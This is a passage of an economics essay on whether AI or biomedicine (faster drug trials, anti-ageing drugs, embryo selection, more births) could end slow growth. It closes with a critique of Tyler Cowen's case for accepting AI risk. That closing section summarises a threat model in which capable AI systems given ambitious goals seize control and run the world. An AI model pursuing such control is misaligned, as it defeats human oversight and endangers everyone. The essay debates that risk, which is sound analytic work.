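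Liver chips look like a promising early substitute. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (Soheili, Gilzad Kohan and colleagues, 2026) describes these small devices, which keep human liver cells alive in conditions like those in the body. In a test with 27 drugs and other compounds, the chips identified 87 percent of those that harm the liver, without wrongly flagging any harmless ones. Animal tests and ordinary cell tests usually identify 50 to 70 percent. This is the kind of gain in predictive validity that Scannell and Bosley had in mind, but 27 compounds is a small test, and liver damage is easier to reproduce in a dish than Alzheimer's disease or ageing.

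### How much a better drug shortens a trial

Amodei's strongest reply is that a much more effective drug needs a much smaller trial. Statisticians have a standard formula for trials that count events such as fractures or deaths. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, with equal numbers of patients on the drug and on a placebo,

events needed ≈ 31 ÷ (ln h)²

where h is the risk on the drug divided by the risk without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a drug cuts the risk by 20 percent, h is 0.8. Suppose that 2 percent of untreated patients break a bone each year, and that the trial lasts three years.

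| Cut in the risk of fracture | Fractures needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 11,700 |
| 50% | 65 | 1,450 |
| 80% | 12 | 340 |

The trial in the first row is about as large as real osteoporosis trials. A drug that halved the risk would need about one-eighth as many patients. Alternatively, a company could enrol the same 11,700 patients and record the 65 fractures it needs in under five months, if the drug worked immediately. Teslo's example shows that a drug may need an enormous trial even when its success is predictable, but not that a much stronger drug would need one.

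Once a good treatment exists, doctors often can't ethically give high-risk patients a placebo, so a new drug has to beat the old one. Suppose the old drug halves the risk of fracture and the new one cuts it by 80 percent. Because fractures are rare in both groups and the difference between them is smaller, a three-year trial needs about 1,800 patients, instead of the 340 it would need with a placebo. This is a form of the "better than the Beatles" problem, and it would get worse as AI produced more good drugs.

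Rare side effects don't get easier to find as a drug gets stronger. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people. Regulators can accept less certainty for a drug for a deadly cancer than for a pill that millions of healthy people might take for decades to slow ageing. Some harms and benefits also take years to appear, however large the trial is.

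Trials of drugs aimed at the right patients tend to finish sooner. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs developed for patients with particular biological markers spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for others. Adagrasib, which blocks a mutated protein found in some lung cancers, took 2.9 years, while the typical drug for a rare disease took 7.2, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. These examples support Amodei's view that better targeting speeds up trials. But his one-year trials would be about three times as fast as adagrasib's, and the main precedent for that pace is a vaccine tested during a pandemic, when governments covered much of the risk.

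Changes to the rules could save more time. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator has received notice. In the United States, a company generally must also apply to the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time, though that estimate comes from informal interviews with people in the industry. Schiller testified to the US Senate that a growing share of trials is moving to countries with lighter rules for early studies, including Australia and China.

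Amodei wants a different reform. In June 2026 he called for the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. He expects many treatments that work very well "out of the blue", and doesn't want regulators to be too sceptical of them. Teslo would rather have more early trials and better surrogate endpoints. Her proposal seems the safer bet because it would help even if AI's drugs turned out worse than he expects, and it would produce the human data that AI lacks.

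Surrogate endpoints can mislead, because a drug can improve a blood test without helping the patient. Getting one accepted is also slow. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures, and blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than any scientific difficulty. AI could help find such measures, but Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that models used to support a drug's approval should have to predict what happens to real patients, not just agree with other models. It also argues that randomised trials should still be required where nothing else could settle the uncertainty.

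### How AI's drugs have done so far

AI is already very good at designing molecules. Wang and colleagues describe one common method, the diffusion model. Engineers take known molecules and gradually scramble the positions of their atoms until only random noise is left, then train a model to reverse the process. Starting from fresh noise and the shape of a target protein, the trained model can build a new molecule to fit that protein. By one estimate, about 10^60 molecules might make drugs, so chemists could never test more than a tiny fraction of them.

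AI can also design proteins. Santoro (2026), writing for the economics site ProMarket, reports that the company Absci can now design a working antibody, a protein that binds to a particular target, almost from scratch. It tests fewer than a hundred candidates, while older methods screened libraries of millions of compounds. So few tests can be enough even when most designs fail. If each design had an independent 5 percent chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test only 59 to be 95 percent sure of finding at least one that did.

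However, a molecule that binds to a protein may not cure a disease. As Santoro explains, scientists know the rules of chemistry and physics that determine whether a molecule will bind, and they have plenty of data to work with. But they understand only fragments of the biology that determines whether blocking the protein will change the course of the disease.

The few results from human trials fit that distinction. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* describes a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of 75 AI-discovered drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 that had finished Phase 1, 21 (about 87 percent) succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry. Of the ten that had finished Phase 2, four succeeded.

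Santoro calls a 40 percent success rate ordinary for the industry, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* (2026) gives a current average of 29 percent. Ten drugs are too few to show whether the true rate is above either figure, because four successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

The Phase 1 result is harder to attribute to chance, but it may reflect which drugs companies chose more than the use of AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A familiar target makes a drug more likely to pass Phase 1 without making it any more likely to work in Phase 2.

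Two years later, people are still arguing over the same small sample. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026), a review published in October, also relies on it and concludes that AI has not yet reduced the failure rate of cancer drugs in trials. *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Benny and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI-assisted drug's chance of approval at about 8 to 12 percent, the usual rate for the industry. Santoro reports a more hopeful calculation by Boston Consulting Group, in which AI roughly doubles the odds, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. It assumes that AI drugs will do as well as others in Phase 3, where they have no record yet. In August 2026, Transformer could find no drug on the market that anyone had labelled as AI-discovered.

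### Rentosertib, and what faster discovery saves

Rentosertib is the drug that comes closest to testing AI's choice of target. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI picked the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. Santoro reports that going from the choice of target to a candidate ready for safety tests took about 18 months and $2.6 million, compared with the usual four to six years.

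*Redefining drug discovery* describes the Phase 2a trial, which enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and compared three doses with a placebo over 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was the volume of air patients could force out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease advances. This volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo.

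That is encouraging, because existing drugs mostly slow the decline. But the trial mainly tested safety. Because it had so few patients, the uncertainty range for the gain ran from 11 to 186 millilitres and overlapped with the range for the placebo. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether patients live longer.

Rentosertib still has to get through Phase 3 and review, which take an average of 3.3 and 1.3 years. At that pace, a Phase 3 trial that began late in 2026 would lead to approval in about 2031. AI greatly shortened the search for the drug, but volunteers first took it around the start of 2022, so the trials and review would have taken more than nine years, close to the usual time.

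The same arithmetic applies to drugs in general. Suppose AI cuts discovery from 4.5 years to 1.5 and nothing else changes:

before: 4.5 (discovery) + 1 (preclinical) + 8.3 (trials) + 1.3 (review) = 15.1 years

after: 1.5 + 1 + 8.3 + 1.3 = 12.1 years

The whole process is 20 percent shorter, and it would be only 30 percent shorter even if discovery took no time. Trials limit the speed here, and Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, sees the same problem in research as a whole. Reading papers and thinking up hypotheses might take only 5 percent of a project's time, with the rest spent winning grants, getting approvals, recruiting patients and waiting for mice to grow.

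Companies can also reduce those delays. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It managed this mainly by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. AI could help plan such changes, but people must pay for them and carry them out.

Getting new drugs three years sooner is a one-off gain. The number of new drugs each year rises permanently only if companies test more candidates or a larger share of them succeed. Testing more is expensive, and some large companies already have more promising drugs than they can afford to develop. The chief executive of Formation Bio, which tries to make trials more efficient, recalls offering an exciting candidate to a large company and being told it already had too many to fund, according to The Century of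 Biology.

A higher success rate helps most in Phase 2. Santoro puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in Phase 1, $13 million in Phase 2, and $20 million or much more in Phase 3. If a Phase 3 trial costs $20 million and the success rates are those given at the start of this section, companies spend about $170 million on trials per approved drug. If AI raises the Phase 1 success rate from 52 to 87 percent and changes nothing else, that cost falls by only 12 percent, to about $150 million, because most of the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 fail in later, more expensive trials. Doubling only the Phase 2 success rate would cut the cost by 39 percent, from $170 million to about $104 million.

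Companies have managed gains of that size before. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed, according to *The Century of Biology*. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* reports that Pfizer raised its Phase 2 success rate from 19 to 53 percent with the help of biological markers that show early on whether a drug is doing what it should. Both methods use data from people to help companies choose better targets or drop bad ones sooner. AI could extend these methods to many more diseases, but we would need well over ten finished Phase 2 trials to show that it had.

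## Whether biomedical advances could transform society by themselves

Even if most drugs stay slow to develop, a few treatments could change society a great deal. A drug that slowed ageing could keep people healthy and working for longer. Parents could select or edit embryos to have more capable children. More births or longer research careers would increase the number of people looking for new ideas. None of these changes would depend on advanced AI, and each would affect a different part of the growth equations.

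### What a longer life is worth

In *The Value of Life* (2006), economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that the gains in American life expectancy over the twentieth century were worth more than $1.2 million to a typical person in 2000. They valued the gains since 1970 at about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly half of GDP, and a 1 percent reduction in cancer deaths at $500 billion.

Figures like these rest on the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how people trade money against small risks of death. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,150 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they value one life at $11.5 million. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) uses this figure as the average for American adults aged 25 to 65, then calculates how much people would pay for different improvements.

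In the model, a 60-year-old would pay about $258,000 for an extra year of life expectancy if health kept declining at the usual pace, and about $379,000 if the extra year came from slower ageing, which would also improve health. Replacing a year of illness with a year of good health, without extending life, would be worth about $537,000.

For the whole United States, slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy is worth $37.6 trillion, about twice its 2017 GDP. Adding ten years is worth $366.8 trillion. Each further year is worth a little less to any one person, but its total value hardly falls because the population becomes larger and older. Spread over time, an extra year of life expectancy is worth about 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually in the countries that Scott, Ashwin and colleagues studied in *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*.

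The exact sums are uncertain, as Scott and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, they measure what people would be willing to pay, and a person who lives an extra healthy year doesn't produce $379,000 of goods. GDP doesn't include these gains, as NBER's *The Value of Health and Longevity* notes, so the effect on growth depends on what healthier people do with the extra time.

### Whether healthier countries become richer

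Improving health has often looked like a way to speed up economic growth. One study suggested that eliminating malaria could raise annual growth in income per person in sub-Saharan Africa by as much as 2.6 percentage points. But poor health usually comes with other disadvantages, so simply comparing healthy and unhealthy countries can't show how much of the income gap is due to health.

In *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2007) used the medical advances of the 1940s as a kind of natural experiment. Penicillin, streptomycin and the insecticide DDT became available around the world at about the same time, and they helped most in countries where many people had been dying of the diseases they prevented or cured. Acemoglu and Johnson used each country's earlier death rates from those diseases to predict how much its life expectancy would rise. The predictions were correlated with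 changes in life expectancy after 1940 but not before, which suggests that they captured the effect of the medical advances.

A 1 percent rise in life expectancy increased population by about 1.7 to 2 percent over the next 40 to 60 years. Total output did not clearly rise, and output per person fell relative to countries with smaller health gains. The estimates rule out any positive effect on income per person over that period.

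The explanation is that more people had to share the same land and, at first, the same buildings and machines. Once the economy has had time to build more capital, the effect is

change in income per person = (labour's share × gain in productivity and skills − land's share × gain in population) ÷ (1 − capital's share)

Suppose labour receives 50 percent of income, capital 30 percent and land 20 percent. If population grows 1.85 percent for each 1 percent rise in life expectancy, income per person falls by about 0.5 percent unless people become more productive. Their productivity and skills would have to rise by about 0.74 percent to cancel the loss.

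In *Disease and Development Revisited* (2013), David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink objected that the countries with the largest health gains had started with the worst health. They argued that poor initial health alone would have slowed later growth, mainly because sick children become less productive adults. If so, the original study attributed the harm from earlier disease to the improvement in health. Acemoglu and Johnson replied with three further tests, including one that used life expectancy in 1900 to allow for such delayed effects, and still found no evidence that longer lives raised income per person.

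This disagreement matters a good deal for poor countries, but the result is less relevant to a future drug against ageing. In a rich country, land has such a small share of income that the drag from a larger population almost disappears. The new medicines of the 1940s also saved many children, whereas a drug against ageing would mostly add older adults, so its economic effect would depend mainly on whether those adults work.

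### Ten more working years

If people live to 90 instead of 80 and births stay constant, the population eventually grows by 12.5 percent. If everyone still works for 40 years, the extra people are all retired and output per person falls by about 11 percent. If everyone works for 50 years, the workforce grows by a quarter and output per person rises by about 11 percent, provided that the extra workers are as productive as the rest and have the equipment they need.

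Longer careers would also increase the amount of research. With 25 percent more researchers and the usual estimates of λ/β, technology would end up 8 to 14 percent above its old path. Together, the two effects would eventually make people 20 to 27 percent richer. If this took 40 years, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, the same as Cowen expects from AI. But this is only a level effect, so the extra growth would end after careers stopped getting longer.

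The change could in principle happen faster. If a drug immediately gave ten more healthy years to everyone near retirement, almost nobody would retire for a decade and the workforce would grow by an extra 2.5 percent a year. But people who start treatment late would probably gain less, and many would prefer to spend the extra years on something other than work.

Older researchers may also contribute less than one would expect from their number. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that when a leading life scientist died early, newcomers published more in that scientist's field, and their papers were often influential. Eminent scientists who worked for another ten years might hold some newcomers back.

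Better health could bring some people below retirement age back to work. *The longevity dividend* suggests that longevity science may be "the most powerful economic productivity lever of all time". It cites more than 2.6 million working-age people in the United Kingdom who are out of the labour market because of long-term illness, at a cost of about £150 billion a year. Even if all of them returned to work, the number of people working in Britain would rise by only about 8 percent, and that increase would happen only once.

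### The state of trials against ageing

Curing individual diseases adds little to life expectancy. Eliminating cancer would add only about 2.2 years, according to *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging*, because people who avoid cancer remain at risk of heart disease, dementia and the other illnesses of old age. A gain of ten years would almost certainly require slowing ageing.

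Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), who work in the field and are hopeful about it, acknowledge in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* that no treatment has been proven to slow ageing in people. Results in mice are much better. A programme run by the US National Institute on Aging tests each candidate drug in genetically varied mice at three laboratories. Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life in at least one sex. The best single drug, rapamycin, raised median lifespan by 23 percent in males and 26 percent in females, and it works even when treatment begins in middle age.

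These results warrant caution. Nine of the fourteen treatments worked only in males. About 80 percent of the mice die of cancer, so a drug that only prevented tumours could lengthen a mouse's life considerably while adding very little to a person's. Rapamycin seems to do more than that. Nine of the ten signs of ageing that researchers looked for in various organs were less common in treated mice, although the difference was statistically clear for only five.

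Testing such a drug properly in people would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most human studies so far have been small and looked mainly at safety. A cheaper plan, the Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial, would test whether metformin, a common diabetes drug, delays the first of several diseases of old age. Its organisers agreed with the FDA on how to measure success, but after nearly a decade they still haven't raised the roughly $50 million they need. Metformin is off patent and very cheap, so no company would earn much from a positive result. It may also be the wrong drug, since the mouse programme could not confirm earlier reports that it lengthens life.

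Private investors are funding other approaches. Altos Labs started with $3 billion from investors, 60 times the cost of the TAME trial, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). It is one of several companies that hope to rejuvenate cells by reprogramming them, which means switching on genes that are normally active in embryos.

The first human test of this idea began in April 2026, when a doctor injected a treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man with glaucoma. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, explains that a virus carries three genes into the cells that form the optic nerve, and an antibiotic switches them on. If the patient stops taking the antibiotic, the genes switch off again. This is an important precaution, because cells that go too far back towards an embryonic state could become cancerous. The trial will include at most 12 people with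 glaucoma and its first phase, which tests only safety, may last up to five years. Life Biosciences, the company running it, says it is not attempting to rejuvenate the whole body at this stage. (Its co-founder David Sinclair is also one of the three economists and biologists behind the $37.6 trillion estimate.)

Other teams are trying less exotic methods. XPRIZE Healthspan, a $101 million competition, chose 20 finalists in August and gave ten of them $1 million each (XPRIZE, 2026). The ten are testing existing drugs, supplements, antibodies and other treatments (Park, 2026, *Which Anti-Aging Ideas Actually Work?*). One Japanese team uses tiny particles extracted from parsley, which reduced inflammation in a group of 40 people.

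According to University of Utah Health's *A New Chapter in Healthy Aging* (2026), the finalists will run trials of up to a year between 2026 and 2029 in adults aged 50 to 90, and an independent centre will analyse the data. The finalists have to improve participants' muscle, brain and immune function. A year is long enough to show that 70-year-olds have become stronger, but far too short to show that they will live longer. Faster trials of longevity would need a reliable measure of how quickly someone is ageing. Austad and colleagues have found promising candidate measures in the blood and tissues of long-lived mice, but nobody knows yet whether these work in people.

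### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as height or IQ. The parents can then pick the embryo with the highest score.

The expected gain depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score:

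expected gain in IQ ≈ c × 15 × √(v ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of people's differences in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by two because siblings differ less from one another than strangers do. The number c is how many standard deviations the best of a group usually is above the group's average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

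| Embryos to choose from | Score explains 50% | Score explains 33% | Score explains 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 9.4 points | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 15.3 points | 8.4 points |

The 50 percent column gives Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2014 estimates, which assumed a much better score than anyone had then. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extends their work using data from 2016 and 2017, and puts the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at about 9 points. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that the scores available then would give an average gain of about 2.5 points. They also studied large families with grown children, and found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

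Companies now promise more. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including intelligence, as CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports. The company's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. This is presumably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because a 14.3-point advantage over the average embryo would exceed even Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. If so, the highest-scoring embryo would be about 7 points above average, but only if the score is as accurate as the company believes.

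According to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026), professional organisations have called such promises premature and reckless, although scientists are divided. A test for a single-gene disease, such as sickle cell anaemia, can give a definite answer, while a polygenic score shows only that the odds are higher or lower. Polygenic scores also tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect the kind of home that parents provide, which siblings share.

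Suppose that embryo selection raised IQ by 9 points and that the pool of potential researchers consisted of everyone with an IQ above 130. About 3 percent of American babies are conceived through IVF. If all their parents selected embryos for IQ, the pool would eventually grow by about 8 percent. With λ/β at one-half, technology would end up about 4 percent above its old path.

If every baby in the country were conceived and selected this way, the pool would become 3.5 times as large. Technology would eventually be almost twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been. If that took a century, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to technology's annual growth rate. But a child conceived in 2027 would be unlikely to start a research career before the early 2050s, and selected children would take another 40 years to fill the research workforce.

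Repeating the process for three generations would multiply the pool about 18-fold and leave technology roughly four times as advanced, if each round really added another 9 points. The last of those children would start work more than 80 years from now. Shulman and Bostrom considered avoiding this delay by turning cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, and breeding several generations in the laboratory before any child was born. They estimated that five rounds, choosing one embryo in ten each time, could add as much as 65 points. Researchers have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, but a human version would first have to be shown to be safe, and the genetic scores might be badly wrong for people so far outside the range of the data.

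Editing embryos directly would not require so many of them. But it is far better suited to preventing diseases caused by one gene than to raising IQ. A worthwhile change in IQ would require a great many edits, and scientists often don't know which of several neighbouring variants is responsible for an effect. An edit in the wrong place could also pass to every later generation.

The law is another obstacle. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2015, the US Congress barred the FDA from considering trials of heritable editing, and it has renewed the ban in later budgets. British clinics may test embryos only for serious inherited conditions. American clinics have much more freedom to offer embryo selection, which is why most of the companies are there.

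Some objections would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, worries that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that embryo screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. That pressure could spread screening quickly, which would increase its effect on growth, but parents who felt they had no choice might not see the result as progress.

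### More people

Longer lives and better embryo selection both raise the level of research effort. A lasting rise in births could raise the growth rate of that effort, and so the long-run rate of technological progress. If the number of researchers grew one percentage point faster every year, technological progress would eventually be 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points faster, on the usual estimates of λ/β.

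American women now have about 1.6 children on average. Without immigration, that would eventually shrink the population by about 0.9 percent a year. Returning to 2.1 children, the number that keeps a population stable, would add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points to annual technological progress, compared with letting the population shrink. To make the population grow by 1 percent a year, women would need to have about 2.8 children.

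Medicine could help people who want children later in life. Rapamycin slows ovarian ageing in mice, so a drug that extended healthy life might also extend the years when women can have children. But a fertility treatment wouldn't replace the income that parents give up to raise children, and that loss is one of the main reasons families became smaller. As with embryo selection, it would also take about 25 years before any extra children could contribute to research.

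Even an end to ageing would not produce lasting population growth on its own. If nobody died of old age and couples kept having 1.6 children, each generation would be a fifth smaller than the one before, and the population would level off at perhaps two to three times its present size. It would keep growing only if people used their longer lives to have more children.

### How biomedicine compares with AI

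| | AI | Slower ageing | Selected embryos or more births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more worker | Computing time to run another copy | Treatment that keeps an existing worker healthy | Pregnancy, upbringing and some 25 years of education |
| Time per generation | Months for a new model | 10 to 15 years for a new drug | 25 to 30 years |
| Self-improvement | AI already does part of AI research | Weak, through more years of human research | Possible, but each round takes a generation |
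| Physical limits | Chips, electricity and robots | The time it takes to observe ageing | Number of embryos and length of childhood |
| Regulatory limits | Few in software, more in medicine and transport | Drug approval, with no accepted measure of ageing | Bans on editing and, in some countries, on selection |
| Share of the economy reached | Mainly computer work until robots improve | Every job that older people can do | Every job, with the largest effect in research |
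| Visibility in GDP | High if automation spreads widely | Extra work counts but extra healthy life doesn't | Almost none for 20 years, then gradual |

One advantage of biomedicine over AI is that healthier people can do every kind of work, including the nursing and plumbing that are hardest for AI, so better health would strengthen many weak links at once. But lengthening careers by ten years would strengthen them by only about a quarter, while the number of AI workers has no comparable limit.

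AI could change society faster than biomedicine mainly because it is easier to copy. A company could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher within a week of training it, but nobody can copy a trained scientist. Apart from engineered pathogens, which could spread in weeks, biomedicine changes society only as fast as people are born, educated and treated. A feedback loop that requires children to grow up in each round can't speed up enough to produce explosive growth.

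A medical advance can change how people live even when growth is slow. The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, did not depend on computers. Economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found that as young unmarried women gained legal access to it around 1970, more of them trained as doctors and lawyers and married later. The pill helped transform family life and women's careers while productivity growth was slowing.

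A drug that delayed old age by ten years could change at least as much. People might start second careers at 60, wait much longer to inherit, and spend decades as healthy great-grandparents. Governments would have to rewrite pension systems designed for people who stop working in their sixties. People in senior jobs and political office could stay there longer, and property owners could keep their property longer, which would be a considerable disruption for everyone waiting to take their place.

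The unmeasured benefit could rival the whole productivity slowdown since 1970. If an extra year of life expectancy is worth 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually, ten extra years are worth 40 to 50 percent. Gaining them over 30 years would be like adding 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, and hardly any of it would appear in GDP. Because these ten years would come on top of the recent trend, life expectancy would have to rise by about five years per decade in total. Even in the first half of the twentieth century, Americans gained only 3.8 years per decade.

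Cowen's suggestion about biomedicine is plausible if "radical" refers to how people live, though probably not on the timescale he has in mind for AI. A trial that began in 2027 and followed people until they developed the diseases of old age would take at least five years, and more likely ten or fifteen. Unless one of today's candidate treatments works far better than the evidence so far suggests, a medical transformation of this size is unlikely before the middle of the century.

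## The argument that slow change is ending anyway, and what it implies for AI risk

Cowen set biomedicine aside in his March 2023 Marginal Revolution post because his subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some AI researchers and writers were arguing that advanced AI might well kill everyone. Cowen didn't try to refute them on technical grounds. His argument runs roughly as follows.

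1. Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, with their country dominant abroad and technology changing slowly.
2. This calm will end soon, whatever anyone decides about AI.
3. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
4. Every specific forecast of the distant future is therefore unlikely to come true, including forecasts of extinction.
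5. Since disruption is coming anyway, society should at least get something in return, and AI could bring immense benefits.
6. So society should "take the plunge".

He still supported research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and had funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He also had a geopolitical reason for going ahead. American companies led in AI, he saw no prospect of an international agreement, and he thought waiting might only mean facing the same problem with Chinese systems.

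### Whether the calm would end without AI

American dominance could fade for reasons unrelated to AI, and Cowen pointed to Ukraine and Taiwan. But without AI, productivity growth would probably stay slow or get slower as populations stop growing, and a medical transformation is unlikely before the middle of the century. AI is the main thing that might end the period of slow technological change, so Cowen can't treat AI's disruption as something that would have happened anyway.

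This matters because his argument assumes that upheaval is coming regardless, so it doesn't count the harms of upheaval against AI and considers only AI's benefits. That is reasonable for the effects of a war over Taiwan that would happen with or without AI. But any danger that AI adds, including the risk of extinction, still counts in full.

Cowen's claim is more convincing for a single company or country. If one laboratory stopped, the others would carry on, and its staff would live through the same upheaval. But this doesn't show that all companies and countries together have no choice.

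Tyler Cowen expected critics to ask whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, replied that he would then work on making the plane safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar objection in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* (April 2023). He agrees that rapid change is under way and that the United States must stay ahead of China, but he doesn't accept that the only choices are stasis and plunging in. He calls for a huge research effort on alignment, modelled on the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, and for independent testing of powerful models before release. He recalls that in March 2020 a German health minister said there was no need to act because Covid wasn't worrying, then said two days later that it was inevitable, so acting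 was pointless.

### What people could have foreseen about fire

Nobody in Gutenberg's workshop could have predicted the Wars of Religion, let alone the Industrial Revolution. Mowshowitz, in a nearly line-by-line reply to Cowen's post, thinks this sets the standard for prediction too high. An observer of the first humans to control fire could not have described a modern city, but might have correctly guessed in general terms that humans would harness more and more of nature, spread across the Earth, and gradually destroy much of what other animals depended on.

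People can also foresee how a technology will fail without foreseeing how it will change society. An engineer may know that a particular reactor design can melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect politics in 50 years. Some arguments about AI risk are engineering claims of this kind. Aschenbrenner's main worry is that nobody has a convincing technical plan for controlling systems much more capable than people.

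Cowen's examples all turned out well on balance, at least for the people now judging them. That is a guide to AI only if it happened for a reason that also applies to AI, rather than by luck. One possible reason is that people used new tools for their own purposes and corrected their mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks this won't carry over to AI. He agrees with Cowen about almost every earlier invention, and even about the chatbots of 2023, because these were tools. He expects later systems to be smarter and faster than people and easy to copy. He argues that someone will give them ambitious goals, and that because taking control helps achieve almost any ambitious goal, such systems will by default end up running the world. He thinks most of the resulting futures would be terrible for humans, whatever the details.

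This argument has fewer steps than the ones Cowen mocked, but it still has weak points. For example, it assumes that people couldn't keep enough powerful AI systems under their control to restrain the rest.

### Uncertainty and safety

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

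He then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument, such as one that starts from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk close to zero. But several times in prehistory a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out, which suggests a risk close to 100 percent. Cowen would need to argue for one comparison over the other, and he hadn't. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that estimates should start from zero because humans have never gone extinct. That is sensible for asteroids, which have been around throughout human history, but a record from before advanced AI existed is weak evidence about its risk.

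Another way to estimate the chance of extinction is to count outcomes, though the answer depends on how one divides them up. The method follows what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which gives all outcomes the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. If AI could lead to a hundred different futures and extinction is only one of them, extinction has a 1 percent chance by this method.

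| List of outcomes | Number of outcomes | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 2 | 50% |
| Extinction; survival with people in charge; survival with AI in charge | 3 | 33% |
| Extinction through war; through an engineered disease; through an AI takeover; survival | 4 | 75% |
| Extinction; 99 detailed stories in which people survive | 100 | 1% |

Nothing about AI changes from one row to the next. Someone who wants a lower number only has to think of more happy endings.

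Alexander's own advice runs into the same problem. He says that a person who knows nothing at all about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a 50 percent chance, because at most one of them can be true. Mowshowitz makes the opposite mistake to Cowen's when he suggests that a true agnostic should expect disaster, since most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value. That is also just a way of counting. (Alexander's actual estimate, a 33 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, comes from thinking about the question at length and doesn't depend on any such rule.)

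The risk of extinction is the combined probability of all the scenarios that end in it, so it can be high even though Cowen is right that each specific scenario is unlikely. Suppose there are 1,000 detailed futures, each a "distant possibility" with a probability of 0.1 percent. If ten of them end in extinction, the risk is 1 percent, and if 300 do, it is 30 percent.

Perhaps Cowen means that nobody should put a number on the risk, or that any estimate should be a range as wide as 1 to 50 percent. This is a respectable position, but it doesn't support going ahead. Someone who can't rule out a 30 percent chance of disaster needs a strong reason to accept it. Cowen's reason is that he expects faster technological change to do considerably more good than harm, but nobody can foresee that if AI's long-run effects are unpredictable.

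### The best case for Cowen

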